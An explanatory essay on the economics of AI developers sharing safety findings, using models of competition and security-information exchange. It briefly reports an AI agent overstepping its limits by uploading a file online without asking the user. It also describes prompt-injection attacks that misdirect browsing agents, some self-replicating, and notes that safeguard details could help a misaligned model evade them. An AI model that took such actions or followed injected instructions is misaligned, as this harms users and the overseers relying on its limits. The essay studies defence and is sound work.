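# Does sharing safety information reduce its value to the AI developer that shares it?

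## What safety information do AI developers hold, and how could sharing make it worth less?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large models and sell access to them. A developer's safety information is what it learns, while building and running a model, about how the model fails and what harm it could do. Rivals could often use this information because models from different companies tend to share weaknesses. Both researchers and developers have argued that developers should share more of it.

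A developer that tells a rival about a flaw can still use that knowledge to repair its own product, but sharing can make the information less valuable in other ways. The developer may lose customers who chose it because the rival's product was less safe, or lose the use of a test that worked only while nobody outside had seen it. Disclosure can also bring lawsuits. However, the rival may send something useful back, and a rival that has repaired its own flaw is less likely to cause an accident that hurts the whole industry. Whether safety information loses value when a developer shares it depends on which of these effects occur and how strong they are.

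### Five kinds of safety information

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how to make it misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to do this automatically. An early version found a new class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, one of OpenAI's own models. The description of that attack and the data on its success rate are red-teaming results.

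Incident data are records of harm or near misses in training, testing or use. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a minor case in which a user asked an unreleased OpenAI model for the names of lakes above a certain size. The model found the right answer by running code, but its instructions called for a citation from the web, so it uploaded a file to the internet to cite, without asking the user. OpenAI released its report on this case and five other reports on 16 September 2026, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its policy for disclosing cases in which a model behaves in unexpected or worrying ways.

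Evaluation findings are the results of structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, checking for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) presented Anthropic's results that August, and OpenAI published its own in parallel. Such findings can matter a great deal commercially. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

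Test materials are the tasks, prompts and scoring rules that produce those findings. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company often turns a failure it has found into a fixed set of tasks and runs them on successive generations of models. Some of these tasks check whether an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account) gets around an explicit refusal of permission. A developer can publish the scores without releasing the tasks.

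A fix is anything that makes the failure rarer, such as more training, a filter, or tighter limits on what the model is allowed to access. The class of attack that reliably beat GPT-5.1 works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that OpenAI trained against GPT-Red's attacks. To produce those attacks, OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large amount of text.

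The same discovery often exists in several of these forms, and a developer can release one while keeping another private. OpenAI published the success rates above but keeps GPT-Red in-house so that attackers cannot obtain the skills OpenAI trained into it.

### Why "information is non-rival" does not settle the question

Economists call a good non-rival if more than one person can use the same unit of it at the same time. Macmillan's *Private Goods—and Others*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives television as an example because one person watching a show does not stop anyone else from watching it. A sandwich, by contrast, is rival. A good is excludable if its holder can keep other people from using it.

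Paul Romer's *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years* describes rivalry as a fact about production possibilities, or what people can make with what they have, and excludability as the result of a choice about rules. Saylor Academy's *Public Goods and Bads, Open Access, and Shared Resources* notes that excludability also comes in degrees and changes with law and technology. A developer can keep a finding from all outsiders as long as its staff keep quiet. It can also use a confidentiality agreement to share the finding with only a few outsiders, but it can't exclude anyone once it has published the finding.

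Safety information is non-rival in Romer's sense, because ten companies can use one discovery to repair their models and the tenth repair works as well as the first. A finding remains non-rival even if a competitor's knowledge of it cuts into the finder's profits, because the finder can still make exactly the same repair and the loss comes through the market. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* describes a rival resource as one where "more people using it reduces the benefits to others", which could be read loosely to include such a finding.

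Suppose a repair saves a developer 10 in damage from misdirected agents and brings in another 3 from customers who choose the developer because a competitor's agents are less safe. If the developer tells the competitor, which then makes the same repair, the developer still saves the 10 but loses the 3. Non-rivalry therefore guarantees only the value that comes from using the finding.

### The sharer's sum

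The first part is own-use value (O), which is what a finding is worth to the developer for fixing its own models, no matter who else knows it. Five other letters stand for the rest.

- R, the return, is what the developer gets back from others because it shared: their findings, their criticism, perhaps their trust.
- H, shared harm avoided, is the developer's gain from a lower chance that a rival's failure damages the whole industry or the world.
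- E, the competitive edge, is the part of the finding's value that exists only because rivals lack it.
- S, secrecy-dependent value, is the part that disappears because a test, a detection method or an attack stops working once people know about it.
- X, the exposure cost, consists of the lawsuits, regulatory action, lost customers or embarrassment that follow from revealing a problem.

A developer that keeps the finding to itself has O + E + S. If it shares, and sharing wipes out the edge and the secrecy, it has O + R + H − X. Subtract the one from the other and O drops out:

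net gain from sharing = R + H − E − S − X

When the developer shares the finding with only a few recipients, E and S stand for the portion of value that this sharing destroys. O, the own-use value, cancels only if it is the same whether or not the developer shares, which is a fair assumption once the developer has repaired its own model. If attackers learned of the finding before the repair was ready, O would fall too.

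Strictly speaking, only E and S reduce the value of the finding. The developer incurs X because it admitted to something, and would incur it even if the finding were worthless to everyone else. R and H are reasons a developer might share a finding knowing that it will be worth less afterwards.

People who work on disclosure raise much the same items under other names. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which six large developers exchange safety information in confidence. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes sharing as reciprocal (R) and warns that the value of sharing erodes quickly if participants fear competitive disadvantage (E) or regulatory penalties and legal liability (X). In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note,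 among other concerns, that details of a company's safeguards could help adversaries, or a misaligned model, to evade them (S). OpenAI's stated reasons for publishing its incident reports, which IT-Online quotes, come closest to H and R: other developers may meet the same problems as their systems reach similar capabilities, and outsiders can test OpenAI's explanations and improve on its safeguards.

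### One finding, three kinds of recipient

Suppose a developer sells an agent that browses the web, and its red team discovers that instructions hidden in web pages can misdirect the agent. This is a prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens to a confidence trick. Someone who is neither the user nor the AI plants malicious instructions in the material the model reads. The developer retrains its model until the attack rarely works, then considers whom to tell.

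In a similar case in December 2025, OpenAI's internal testing found a new class of prompt injection attack on its browser agent, and the company responded with an update that included a newly trained model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this testing as automated red-teaming meant to find and patch such attacks before criminals use them.

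Rivals can use such a finding only if their agents fall for similar instructions, and the best evidence is that many do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to misdirect 13 leading models. Every model was misdirected at least some of the time, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 test scenarios. Participants could see what succeeded against one model and adapt it for the next, so the results may overstate how well attacks transfer between models, as Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a developer that finds this kind of vulnerability in its own agent has good reason to suspect it in others, so both E and H are probably above zero.

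If the developer tells one rival, the effect depends heavily on which rival it is. A close competitor for the same customers could erase most of the edge by itself, though perhaps not quickly, because it would still have to train its model to fix the flaw. S and X stay small as long as the rival keeps quiet. R is whatever the two companies agree on, and H covers only accidents that this rival might have caused.

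A confidential pool such as the Frontier Model Forum's gives the finding to five competitors at once, any of which may have something to give in return. The Forum's agreement, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, lets recipients use what they learn only for listed safety purposes. That restriction has a limited effect on E, because the permitted uses include improving defences against known attacks, and in this example a rival's better defences are what end the developer's edge. X is low while confidentiality holds, but it would rise if taking part triggered a duty to report to regulators. The Forum expects that companies would then limit what they share.

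Publication reaches everybody, including customers, regulators, small developers outside any pool, and attackers. E is lost entirely. S is at its highest, since attackers can work around a detection method they have read about, and so is X. H covers the most companies, but it could turn negative for a time if attackers use the finding before slower rivals have repaired their agents. Developers still publish. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI described hidden instructions that make an agent copy them into its own outgoing emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI found them on 27 June and published them because the type of attack was new. OpenAI had seen no effects outside simulations, which presumably kept X down.

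Some invented figures show how the arithmetic runs.

| Recipient | R | H | E | S | X | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Confidential pool | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| The public | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | −5 |

On these numbers, the developer should tell only the pool, even though it would lose more of its edge that way than by telling one rival. If customers ignore how well an agent resists hidden instructions, E is zero in every row, and the net gains become +2, +6 and 0.

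The developer can also share different parts of a finding with different audiences. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing kit without the text of the attacks. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models (those that anyone can download), and gave the full data to the British and American government AI institutes. They published only 95 attacks, which worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed commercial models. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar split for information about models in internal use, with summaries for the public and details for regulators and trusted third parties. A government institute sells no competing model, so telling it in confidence lowers E only a little, and it may also help the developer in return. Government red-teamers with access to non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's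 safeguards found weaknesses, and their findings were used to strengthen those safeguards.

The letters are a bookkeeping aid, and a company could not read their values off its accounts. H in particular combines money with harm to the world, which different developers will weigh differently. The letters are also not independent. When a rival repairs its agent, the developer's edge falls and H rises. Fear of X makes every member of a pool more guarded, which reduces R for the others. To avoid counting the same loss twice, E covers customers who leave because a competitor's agent has become safer, and X covers those who leave because they have just read about the developer's own flaw.

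## Why can information lose value when a rival has it too?

Economists have studied the competitive edge, E, since at least 1971. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes an economy in which a piece of news makes one person richer if nobody else has it and is worth nothing if everybody does.

In a simple example, an economy has a single good, corn. Each person has 100 units this year and will have 200 next year if the year is good or 80 if it is bad, and everyone puts the chance of a good year at 60%. People can trade claims on next year's corn, which pay out only if the year turns out to be the kind named in the claim. A claim on one unit of good-year corn costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim on one unit of bad-year corn costs 0.5. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell claims on 80 units of bad-year corn, which will turn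 out to be worthless, for 40 units of today's corn. Those 40 units buy claims on another 133 units of good-year corn, so this person ends up with 333 units instead of 200. The extra 133 units all come from other people, who end up with less. If everyone hears the news at once, nobody will buy claims on bad-year corn, prices adjust, and each person ends up with the same 200 units as before.

Hirshleifer then lets people produce corn as well as trade it. Each person can give up one unit today to have a little more next year, but must choose in advance which kind of year to produce for. News about the coming year is now useful even when everyone has it, because people can produce for the kind of year that is coming. In Hirshleifer's figures, a person has 200 units in a good year if nobody has the news, 202.5 if everyone has it, and 337.5 if that person alone has it. In the sharer's sum, O is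 2.5 (202.5 − 200) and E is 135 (337.5 − 202.5).

Safety findings resemble the version with production, because a developer can fix its model no matter who else knows about the flaw. But there is no general reason for E to be so much larger than O. Hirshleifer's trader can act on the news in an afternoon, whereas a developer benefits from its edge slowly, as customers choose it over a rival.

Hirshleifer also distinguishes foreknowledge, which everyone will eventually learn anyway, from discovery, which stays hidden until someone finds it. A flaw in a model seems to be a discovery, but rivals' red teams and attackers are looking for it too. If a rival would have found the flaw by itself in three months, the developer that shares it gives up only three months of advantage.

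Sometimes the holder of a secret wants it to come out. A person who has quietly bought good-year claims profits when the news spreads and the claims rise in price. A developer that has repaired a flaw has a weaker version of this motive. Customers won't pay extra for resistance to an attack they have never heard of, so the developer may have to publicise the attack to profit from the repair, which also tells rivals what to repair.

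Admati and Pfleiderer (1986), in *A monopolistic market for information*, studied information that more than one trader holds but not everyone knows. In their model, as Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021) summarise it in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets*, a single seller offers news about an asset to a very large number of traders. Traders who act on the news move the asset's price, and anyone watching the price can infer part of the news without paying for it. The news is therefore worth less to each trader as more of them hold it. The seller may earn more by selling to fewer traders, or by adding random error to the news. Giving each trader a different error works best for the seller, because separate errors cancel out across many traders and don't affect the price.

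### One finding, two firms

A small model shows where the lost value goes when the information is a way of cutting costs. Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The price is a − q1 − q2, where q1 and q2 are their outputs, so every extra unit from either firm lowers the price by 1. Economists call this Cournot competition. Each unit costs c to make, and a − c = 30.

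Firm 1 earns (a − q1 − q2 − c1) × q1, where c1 is its own unit cost. Its most profitable output is q1 = (a − c1 − q2)/2, and firm 2's is q2 = (a − c2 − q1)/2. Solving these two equations gives q1 = (a − 2c1 + c2)/3, and firm 1's profit is the square of its output.

Now suppose firm 1 finds a way to cut its unit cost by 3. For an AI developer, this could be a fix that reduces what it spends per thousand tasks on refunds and staff time when agents go wrong.

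| Who uses the finding | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Firm 1 only | 12 | 9 | 144 | 81 | 225 |
| Both firms | 11 | 11 | 121 | 121 | 242 |

The finding is worth 44 to firm 1 if it keeps it and 21 if it shares it, so O is 21 and E is 23. Firm 1's costs are just as low after sharing, but firm 2 now finds it profitable to produce 11 units instead of 9. Firm 1 responds by producing one unit fewer, and the price falls by 1. Firm 1 then earns 11 on each of 11 units instead of 12 on each of 12.

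Firm 2 gains 40 from receiving the finding, and firm 1 loses 23 from sharing it. Both firms would be better off if firm 2 made firm 1 a one-off payment between 23 and 40. If firm 2 paid 30, for example, firm 1 would end up with 151 and firm 2 with 91.

This works only for fairly small improvements. If the finding cuts unit cost by x, sharing it changes joint profit by x(20 − x)/3. Joint profit rises by 17 when x is 3, stays the same when x is 20, and falls when x is larger. If x is 24 and only firm 1 uses the finding, firm 1 earns 676, while firm 2 produces 2 units and earns 4. If both firms use it, each earns 324. Firm 1 would therefore need at least 352 to share the finding, but firm 2 would pay at most 320. Because firm 2 produces so little, sharing the finding saves it little on existing output and mainly turns it into a strong competitor. If x is 30 or more, firm 2 leaves the market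 unless it also gets the finding.

Most safety fixes presumably have a much smaller effect than a cut of 20 out of a margin of 30. The exception would be a finding that determines whether a developer can release a model at all.

The loss also depends on how many rivals learn the finding. With six identical firms in the same market, the finding is worth 28.7 to its holder if no other firm has it. Telling one rival reduces that to 23.0, a loss of 20%, and telling all five reduces it to 3.9, a loss of 87%. An industry-wide pool can still benefit its members because each receives the others' findings. If each of the six firms contributes a different finding that cuts costs by 3, and the savings add up, pooling raises each firm's profit from 22 to 47. However, a firm that took the other five findings and withheld its own would earn 81.

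### From separate markets to identical products

The share of value that a firm loses by telling one rival depends on how closely the two compete. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) gives a more general profit formula, in which γ measures how similar the products are. When γ is 0, the rival's output has no effect on the firm's price. When γ is 0.5, an extra unit from the rival lowers the firm's price half as much as an extra unit of its own. The table applies the formula to the same cost cut of 3 and adds a case where the two firms sell identical products and compete by setting prices.

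| Market | Profit before | Finding kept | Finding shared | Value lost by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate markets (γ = 0) | 225 | 272 | 272 | none |
| Partly similar products (γ = 0.5) | 144 | 185 | 174 | 26% |
| Identical products, firms set quantities | 100 | 144 | 121 | 52% |
| Identical products, firms set prices | 0 | 90 | 0 | all |

In the last row, every customer buys from whichever firm is cheaper, which economists call Bertrand competition. With equal costs, the firms undercut each other until neither makes a profit. If only firm 1 has the finding, its costs are 3 lower, so it can charge just under c, take all 30 units of demand and earn 90. If its rival has the finding too, they undercut each other down to the lower cost, and joint profit falls from 90 to 0. No payment from the rival would therefore persuade firm 1 to share.

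AI developers probably belong in the middle rows. Their models can do many of the same tasks, but customers build products around a particular model and have some trouble switching. Two developers may also compete hard for programmers as customers but barely compete in another market, in which case E depends on which product the finding concerns.

It is unclear whether developers set quantities or prices. The quantity model suits firms that must commit to capacity in advance, as developers do when they order data centres. The price model suits firms that can serve any customer, and developers also publish prices and cut them. Developers with plenty of spare computing power fit the price model better, so they should stand to lose more by sharing.

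### Why a rival cannot easily pay for the finding

Even when a payment between 23 and 40 would benefit both firms, they often cannot agree on one. Arrow (1962) explained why in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until it has the information, and by then it has no need to pay.

A developer might offer to sell a competitor "a new class of prompt injection". The competitor can learn whether its own agent falls for the attack only by trying it. Arrow suggests that such buyers rely on the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose half the findings on offer would cut the competitor's costs by 3 and half would do nothing, so that the average finding is worth 20 to the competitor. A seller with a good finding loses 23 by sharing it, so it won't sell for 20. A competitor that understands this will expect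 the findings still on offer to be useless.

Resale makes the problem worse because any buyer can copy the information at almost no cost and pass it on, so the seller may be paid only once. In the market with six firms, the first buyer's payment would have to compensate the seller for losing its edge over all five rivals.

Arrow thought that legal property rights could only partly help, because it is hard to say where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. A patent on "instructions hidden in a web page" would raise that difficulty. He also pointed out that firms reveal information by using it, and that employees take it with them when they change jobs. Both presumably happen in AI. Anyone with access to a new model can check which old attacks have stopped working, and researchers move between developers. This leakage makes a finding harder to sell, but it also means the developer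 gives up less by sharing it, since some of the advantage would have disappeared anyway.

Developers that trade findings for other findings don't have to set a price, but they still face Arrow's paradox, because each side must commit to the trade before seeing the other's findings.

### News about demand and costs

Many papers from the 1980s study whether competing firms would agree to exchange private news about market conditions, which is a different kind of information. A firm may know something about how much customers will buy from the whole industry, or it may know its own costs. The firms decide whether to exchange this news before they learn whether it is good or bad, and then compete.

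The answers differ sharply between quantity-setting and price-setting firms. This is what firms do when their products are substitutes, meaning that customers buy one instead of the other:

| News about | Firms set quantities | Firms set prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in the whole market | Keep it. A rival that knows demand is high also produces more, and the price rises less. | Share it. A rival that knows demand is high raises its price, so the sharer can charge more too. |
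| The firm's own costs | Share it. A rival that hears of low costs produces less, just when the sharer wants to sell more. | Keep it. A rival that hears of low costs cuts its price, just when the sharer has most to gain from selling. |

Clarke (1983) found that quantity-setting firms have no mutual incentive to pool information about demand unless they can also collude, although society does best when they pool it and keep competing. Kirby (1988) lists three other papers, including one by Esther Gal-Or in 1985, that also found quantity-setting firms never strictly better off sharing. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, showed that two firms do benefit from sharing when they set prices, and that the result reverses again when their products are complements, which customers buy together. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, found the opposite pattern when costs, rather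 than demand, are uncertain. Carl Shapiro's 1986 work on exchanges of cost information agrees with Gal-Or for quantity-setting firms.

The two-firm example can reproduce the left-hand column. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 6 higher or 6 lower than usual, and only firm 1 knows which. Its average profit is 109, against 100 if it knew nothing. If it tells firm 2, its average profit drops to 104. Suppose instead that demand is certain and firm 1's own unit cost is equally likely to be 6 higher or 6 lower than usual. Firm 1 again earns 109 on average if only it knows its cost, but 116 if firm 2 knows too. E is positive in one case and negative in the other, even though the information looks equally sensitive in both.

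The literature had so many special cases that it had begun to look inconclusive. Raith (1996) built a general model that includes nearly all the earlier ones and showed that a few simple principles explain their results. Better information helps the firm that receives it. The effect on the sender depends on how the recipient responds and on whether the sender gains when the two firms' decisions move together.

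Some safety findings contain this kind of news about demand or costs. A developer that discovers an attack that works on everyone's agents learns that customers may soon be warier of agents in general, which is news about demand. A test result showing that its next model needs months of extra safety training is news about its own costs. Rivals would have learned from OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra that they faced less competition for a while. In the quantity-setting model, they would respond by producing more, and OpenAI would be worse off for having told them. Sharing cost news is still the better general policy in that model, because the gains when the news is good outweigh the losses when it is bad.

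A policy like that tempts firms to lie. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) describes a 1993 paper by Amir Ziv on this problem, in which firms choose how much to produce and report their costs to a trade association. The exchange would be valuable if every firm were honest, but a firm gains by understating its costs, because competitors then leave it more of the market. In the two-firm example, if a firm with ordinary costs convinced its rival that they were 6 lower, the rival would cut its output from 10 to 8, and the liar would earn 121 instead of 100. Ziv's remedy is to charge firms more when they report lower costs. The association can give the money to the other members. In some cases, sharing remains worthwhile even with the charge.

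A developer in a safety pool could similarly exaggerate how well its repairs work. This matters more when other members can't check what they are told. They can run a reported attack themselves, but they have to take a report about a near miss in another company's internal systems largely on trust.

Sometimes an outsider owns the information and sells it to several competitors. Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019), in *Information Sale and Competition*, studied a monopolist that sells information about demand. If the customers set prices, the seller earns most by giving all of them its best information. If they set quantities and their products are close substitutes, it earns more by excluding some customers or degrading what it sells. In the paper's examples, the gain from doing so rises from about 7% to 120% as competition intensifies. The seller has more reason to hold back when information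 leaks between customers. The same logic could apply to a security firm that sells forecasts of attacks to AI developers. It applies less well to a repair, which is useful to a buyer whatever its competitors do.

### When competitors share training data

In their work on machine learning, Tsoy and Konstantinov point out that firms in the older literature share information to reduce uncertainty, whereas firms that share data want to improve their products or lower their costs. Safety findings can be used in the same way, since a developer that receives a set of successful attacks can train its model to resist them.

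In the model, two firms each have a set of data, and more data lowers a firm's unit cost. The part of the cost that data can remove is proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the number of examples. A high β means an easy learning task, in which a firm gets most of the benefit from its first few examples. All the data come from the same source, so one firm's examples are as useful as the other's. The firms share either all their data or none, without payment, and they share only if both expect higher profits.

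If the firms set quantities, firm i agrees to merge when

(2 − γ) × [1/n_i^β − 1/(n_1 + n_2)^β] > γ × [1/n_j^β − 1/n_i^β]

The left side is the firm's own cost saving, and the right side is the cost advantage over firm j that it would give up. If the products do not compete (γ of zero or less), both firms always agree. Otherwise, the firm with more data agrees only if the other firm brings enough. With β = 1 and nearly identical products, the other firm must bring at least 41% of the combined data. That minimum falls to a third when γ = 0.5.

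Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that this threshold rises as products become more similar and as the learning task becomes easier. They also prove that it is at least as high when firms set prices. When firms compete on price with nearly identical products, the threshold approaches 50%, so two firms of unequal size would never both agree to share.

If the firms can bargain over how much to share, the smaller one gives all its data. The larger one gives nearly everything to a rival of similar size and almost nothing to a much smaller one. In simulations with three and four firms, repeated 10,000 times for each setting, firms formed smaller data-sharing groups when their products were more alike or the task was easier. On this account, a large AI developer would trade findings with the rivals closest to its size and share little with small companies, which may need help most.

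Partial sharing can be more precise than that. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, consider two retailers that each know something different about what a customer wants. Both retailers' predictions fail for one type of customer. A trusted intermediary collects both retailers' information and passes it on only when that type of customer appears. Each retailer keeps the customers it could already serve, and the two split the sales that neither would have made. Two AI developers could apply the same rule to safety by sharing only what they know about failures that neither has fixed. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz see no reason for firms in unrelated markets to withhold any information.

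*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) proposes a way for firms to share data without leaving any of them worse off. In the paper's model, firms compete on the quality of their predictions. A firm's profit is its share of customers multiplied by the chance that it makes a customer an acceptable offer, and better predictions raise both.

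Suppose the larger of two firms satisfies 60% of its customers and the smaller satisfies 40%, and customers divide between them in the same proportion. If the firms pooled all their data, each would satisfy 66%. Customers would then divide evenly, and the larger firm's profit per customer in the market would fall from 0.36 to 0.33. Under the proposed contract, the larger firm receives all the data and reaches 66%, while the smaller receives only enough to reach 44%. Customers still divide 60 to 40, and both firms earn 10% more than without sharing.

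Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that no other arrangement could improve one firm's position without harming another's. They also prove that no firm gains by understating how much data it has, as long as each extra data point helps less than the one before. The proof allows fractions of a data point, but rounding to whole points makes little difference.

The researchers tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, dividing 20,000 data points among two to ten imaginary firms. Profits rose by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains when the prediction task was hard and the firms started with similar amounts of data. The real data did not quite satisfy the condition of diminishing returns, so the researchers searched for ways a firm could profit by lying. A firm lying alone could gain at most 0.04%, and when two firms lied at once, either could gain at most 1.4%. These results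 come from simulations on real data, not from real competitors, and they assume that customers respond to quality in a particular way.

The contract would be an awkward way to share safety findings because it protects the leader's edge by withholding data that the pool already has and the weaker firm could use. Withholding data leads to a few poor suggestions when the product recommends hotels, but with safety data it would leave known flaws in a member's product.

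### Which assumptions fit safety findings

The cost-cutting model fits best when a flaw does damage in proportion to use. If misdirected agents cause a certain loss per million tasks, a repair lowers the cost of each task, and a rival with the same repair can profitably expand. If the finding instead prevents one large loss of a fixed size, it doesn't change how much either firm wants to produce. A rival that receives it saves money but competes no harder than before, so E is zero.

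Colin-Mourre and colleagues assume that customers notice quality and move towards it. Shoppers can tell whether a site recommends good hotels, but few customers can tell how well an agent resists hidden instructions. Those who can't tell will not leave because a competitor has caught up. E should therefore be largest for failures that customers see for themselves or that large business customers test for before they buy.

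In all of these models, the recipient can also use the information immediately and for free. In practice, a developer that learns of an attack still has to train its model against it, which takes time and computing power. The sharer keeps its edge until the recipient catches up, and may keep it indefinitely over a small company that cannot afford the training.

Unlike data points in the machine-learning models, safety findings are often not interchangeable. A thousand more examples of a familiar attack resemble ordinary training data, with diminishing returns. But a new class of attack is a single item, so a pool cannot divide it among members in proportion to what each contributed. It may also have no value for a recipient whose model was never vulnerable to it.

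The assumption that a firm can only gain from its rival's weakness fits safety information worst. In the two-firm example, firm 1 earns 144 by keeping its finding secret. Suppose firm 2's unrepaired agents then cause an accident that makes customers everywhere less willing to pay for agents. If the price customers would pay falls by 3, a tenth of the original margin of 30, firm 1's profit drops to 121, the same as it would have earned by sharing.

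## What do economic models predict when the shared information is about security?

In 1998 the US government began encouraging banks, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure to set up bodies for exchanging information about computer attacks. Economists then modeled whether the members would have any reason to contribute. In a model by Gordon and colleagues, two firms would both gain from sharing, but neither has a reason to share. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) presents a model in which it is in each firm's own interest to share part of what it knows, and to share more when the two firms compete more closely.

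### When the recipient spends less on its own security

Each firm in the model by Gordon and colleagues holds data worth stealing, such as its customer records, and loses L if attackers break in. It spends x on security. It also benefits from y, which is the other firm's spending multiplied by the fraction of its security information that the other firm shares. A partner that spends 80 and shares a quarter of what it learns therefore contributes 20. The chance of a break-in, P(x, y), falls as x or y rises, but by less and less each time. The firm chooses x to minimise its total expected cost:

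P(x, y) × L + x

It keeps spending until one more unit of spending would reduce its expected loss by exactly one unit.

Gordon and colleagues deliberately leave the obvious reasons for secrecy out of their model, yet the firms in it still withhold information. Sharing doesn't reduce the benefit a firm gets from its own information, and a firm earns nothing extra when the other firm suffers a break-in. E, S and X are therefore all zero in the sharer's sum.

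The reason is easiest to see when information from the other firm works as well as a firm's own spending, so that P depends only on x + y. Suppose that L is 400 and P is 100/(100 + x + y). A firm on its own then spends 100, faces a 50% chance of a break-in and has a total expected cost of 300. A firm that receives y spends 100 − y, because it wants the same protection as before and the shared information provides some of it for free. The table shows what happens if each firm can share either half of its information or none.

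| Who shares | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends | Chance of a break-in at each firm | Total cost to firm 1 | Total cost to firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 100 | 100 | 50% | 300 | 300 |
| Both firms | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50% | 266.7 | 266.7 |
| Firm 2 only | 50 | 100 | 50% | 250 | 300 |

When both firms share, each spends 66.7 and receives 33.3 worth of protection from the other. If firm 1 stops sharing, firm 2 has to pay for all of its own protection, so it spends 100. Firm 1 still receives half of that, so it needs to spend only 50. This free-riding makes the return from sharing negative, because when firm 1 shares, firm 2 can spend less, and firm 1 then receives 33.3 instead of 50.

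The calculation assumes that firm 2 keeps sharing regardless of what firm 1 does. If firm 2 shared only in exchange, firm 1's cost would be 266.7 if it shared and 300 if it didn't, so it would share.

In the posted version of the paper, Proposition 5 has a sign that seems to contradict all this, since it implies that a firm's cost falls as it shares more. It is a misprint. When the two firms share fractions θ1 and θ2, and each would spend 100 alone, the paper's formula for firm 1's spending becomes

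x1 = 100 × (1 − θ2) / (1 − θ1 × θ2)

When firm 2 shares half its information (θ2 = 1/2), firm 1 spends 50 if it shares nothing, 57.1 if it shares a quarter, 66.7 if it shares half and 80 if it shares three quarters. Its risk stays the same, so its cost rises. The appendix reaches the same result for the general case. More information from firm 2 reduces firm 1's expected loss, and more sharing by firm 1 reduces firm 2's spending. The proof multiplies these two negative effects by each other and by some positive terms. The product is positive, which means firm 1's cost rises as it shares more, and the appendix's next sentence also describes cost as increasing.

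Proposition 5 also states, slightly too strongly, that the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm can gain by changing its own choice) is for both firms to share nothing. One-sided sharing is also an equilibrium, because firm 2 has no reason to stop sharing when its partner withholds. It would pay 300 either way, as the last row of the table shows. But even a tiny cost of sharing, such as the staff time needed to write up a finding, would give firm 2 a reason to withhold.

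### Whether sharing makes the firms safer

In the table, sharing saves money without changing the level of security. Gordon and colleagues also give one example in which sharing improves security and another in which it reduces security.

In one example, the probability of a break-in is P = 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is the firm's own security spending and y is the value of the information it receives. If a break-in would cost 100, a firm that receives no information spends 9 and has a 10% chance of suffering one. If it receives information worth 3, it cuts its spending to 4, but its risk still falls to 5%.

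In the other, P is e^(−x² − 2x)/(y + 1), and a break-in again costs 100. A firm that receives information worth 1 reduces its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its risk of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on security than it loses from extra break-ins.

The results differ because the firm gives up different spending under each formula. When P is 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), each extra unit of spending removes a smaller share of the remaining risk than the unit before, so a firm that cuts back drops its least effective spending. With the exponential formula, each extra unit removes a larger share, so the firm drops its most effective spending. Red-teaming an AI model probably resembles the 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)) case, since testers tend to find the easy attacks early. A safeguard that does little until it is nearly complete would be closer to the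 exponential case.

If someone could force the firms to share at no cost, each firm's total cost would always fall. Each would still spend too little on security, because it would ignore the benefit to the other firm. Suppose both firms in the table had to share everything. If each chose its own spending, they would spend 100 in total. Split evenly, that is 50 each, and each firm's total cost would be 250. Their combined cost would be lowest if each spent 91, which would reduce the chance of a break-in to 35% and each firm's total cost to 233.

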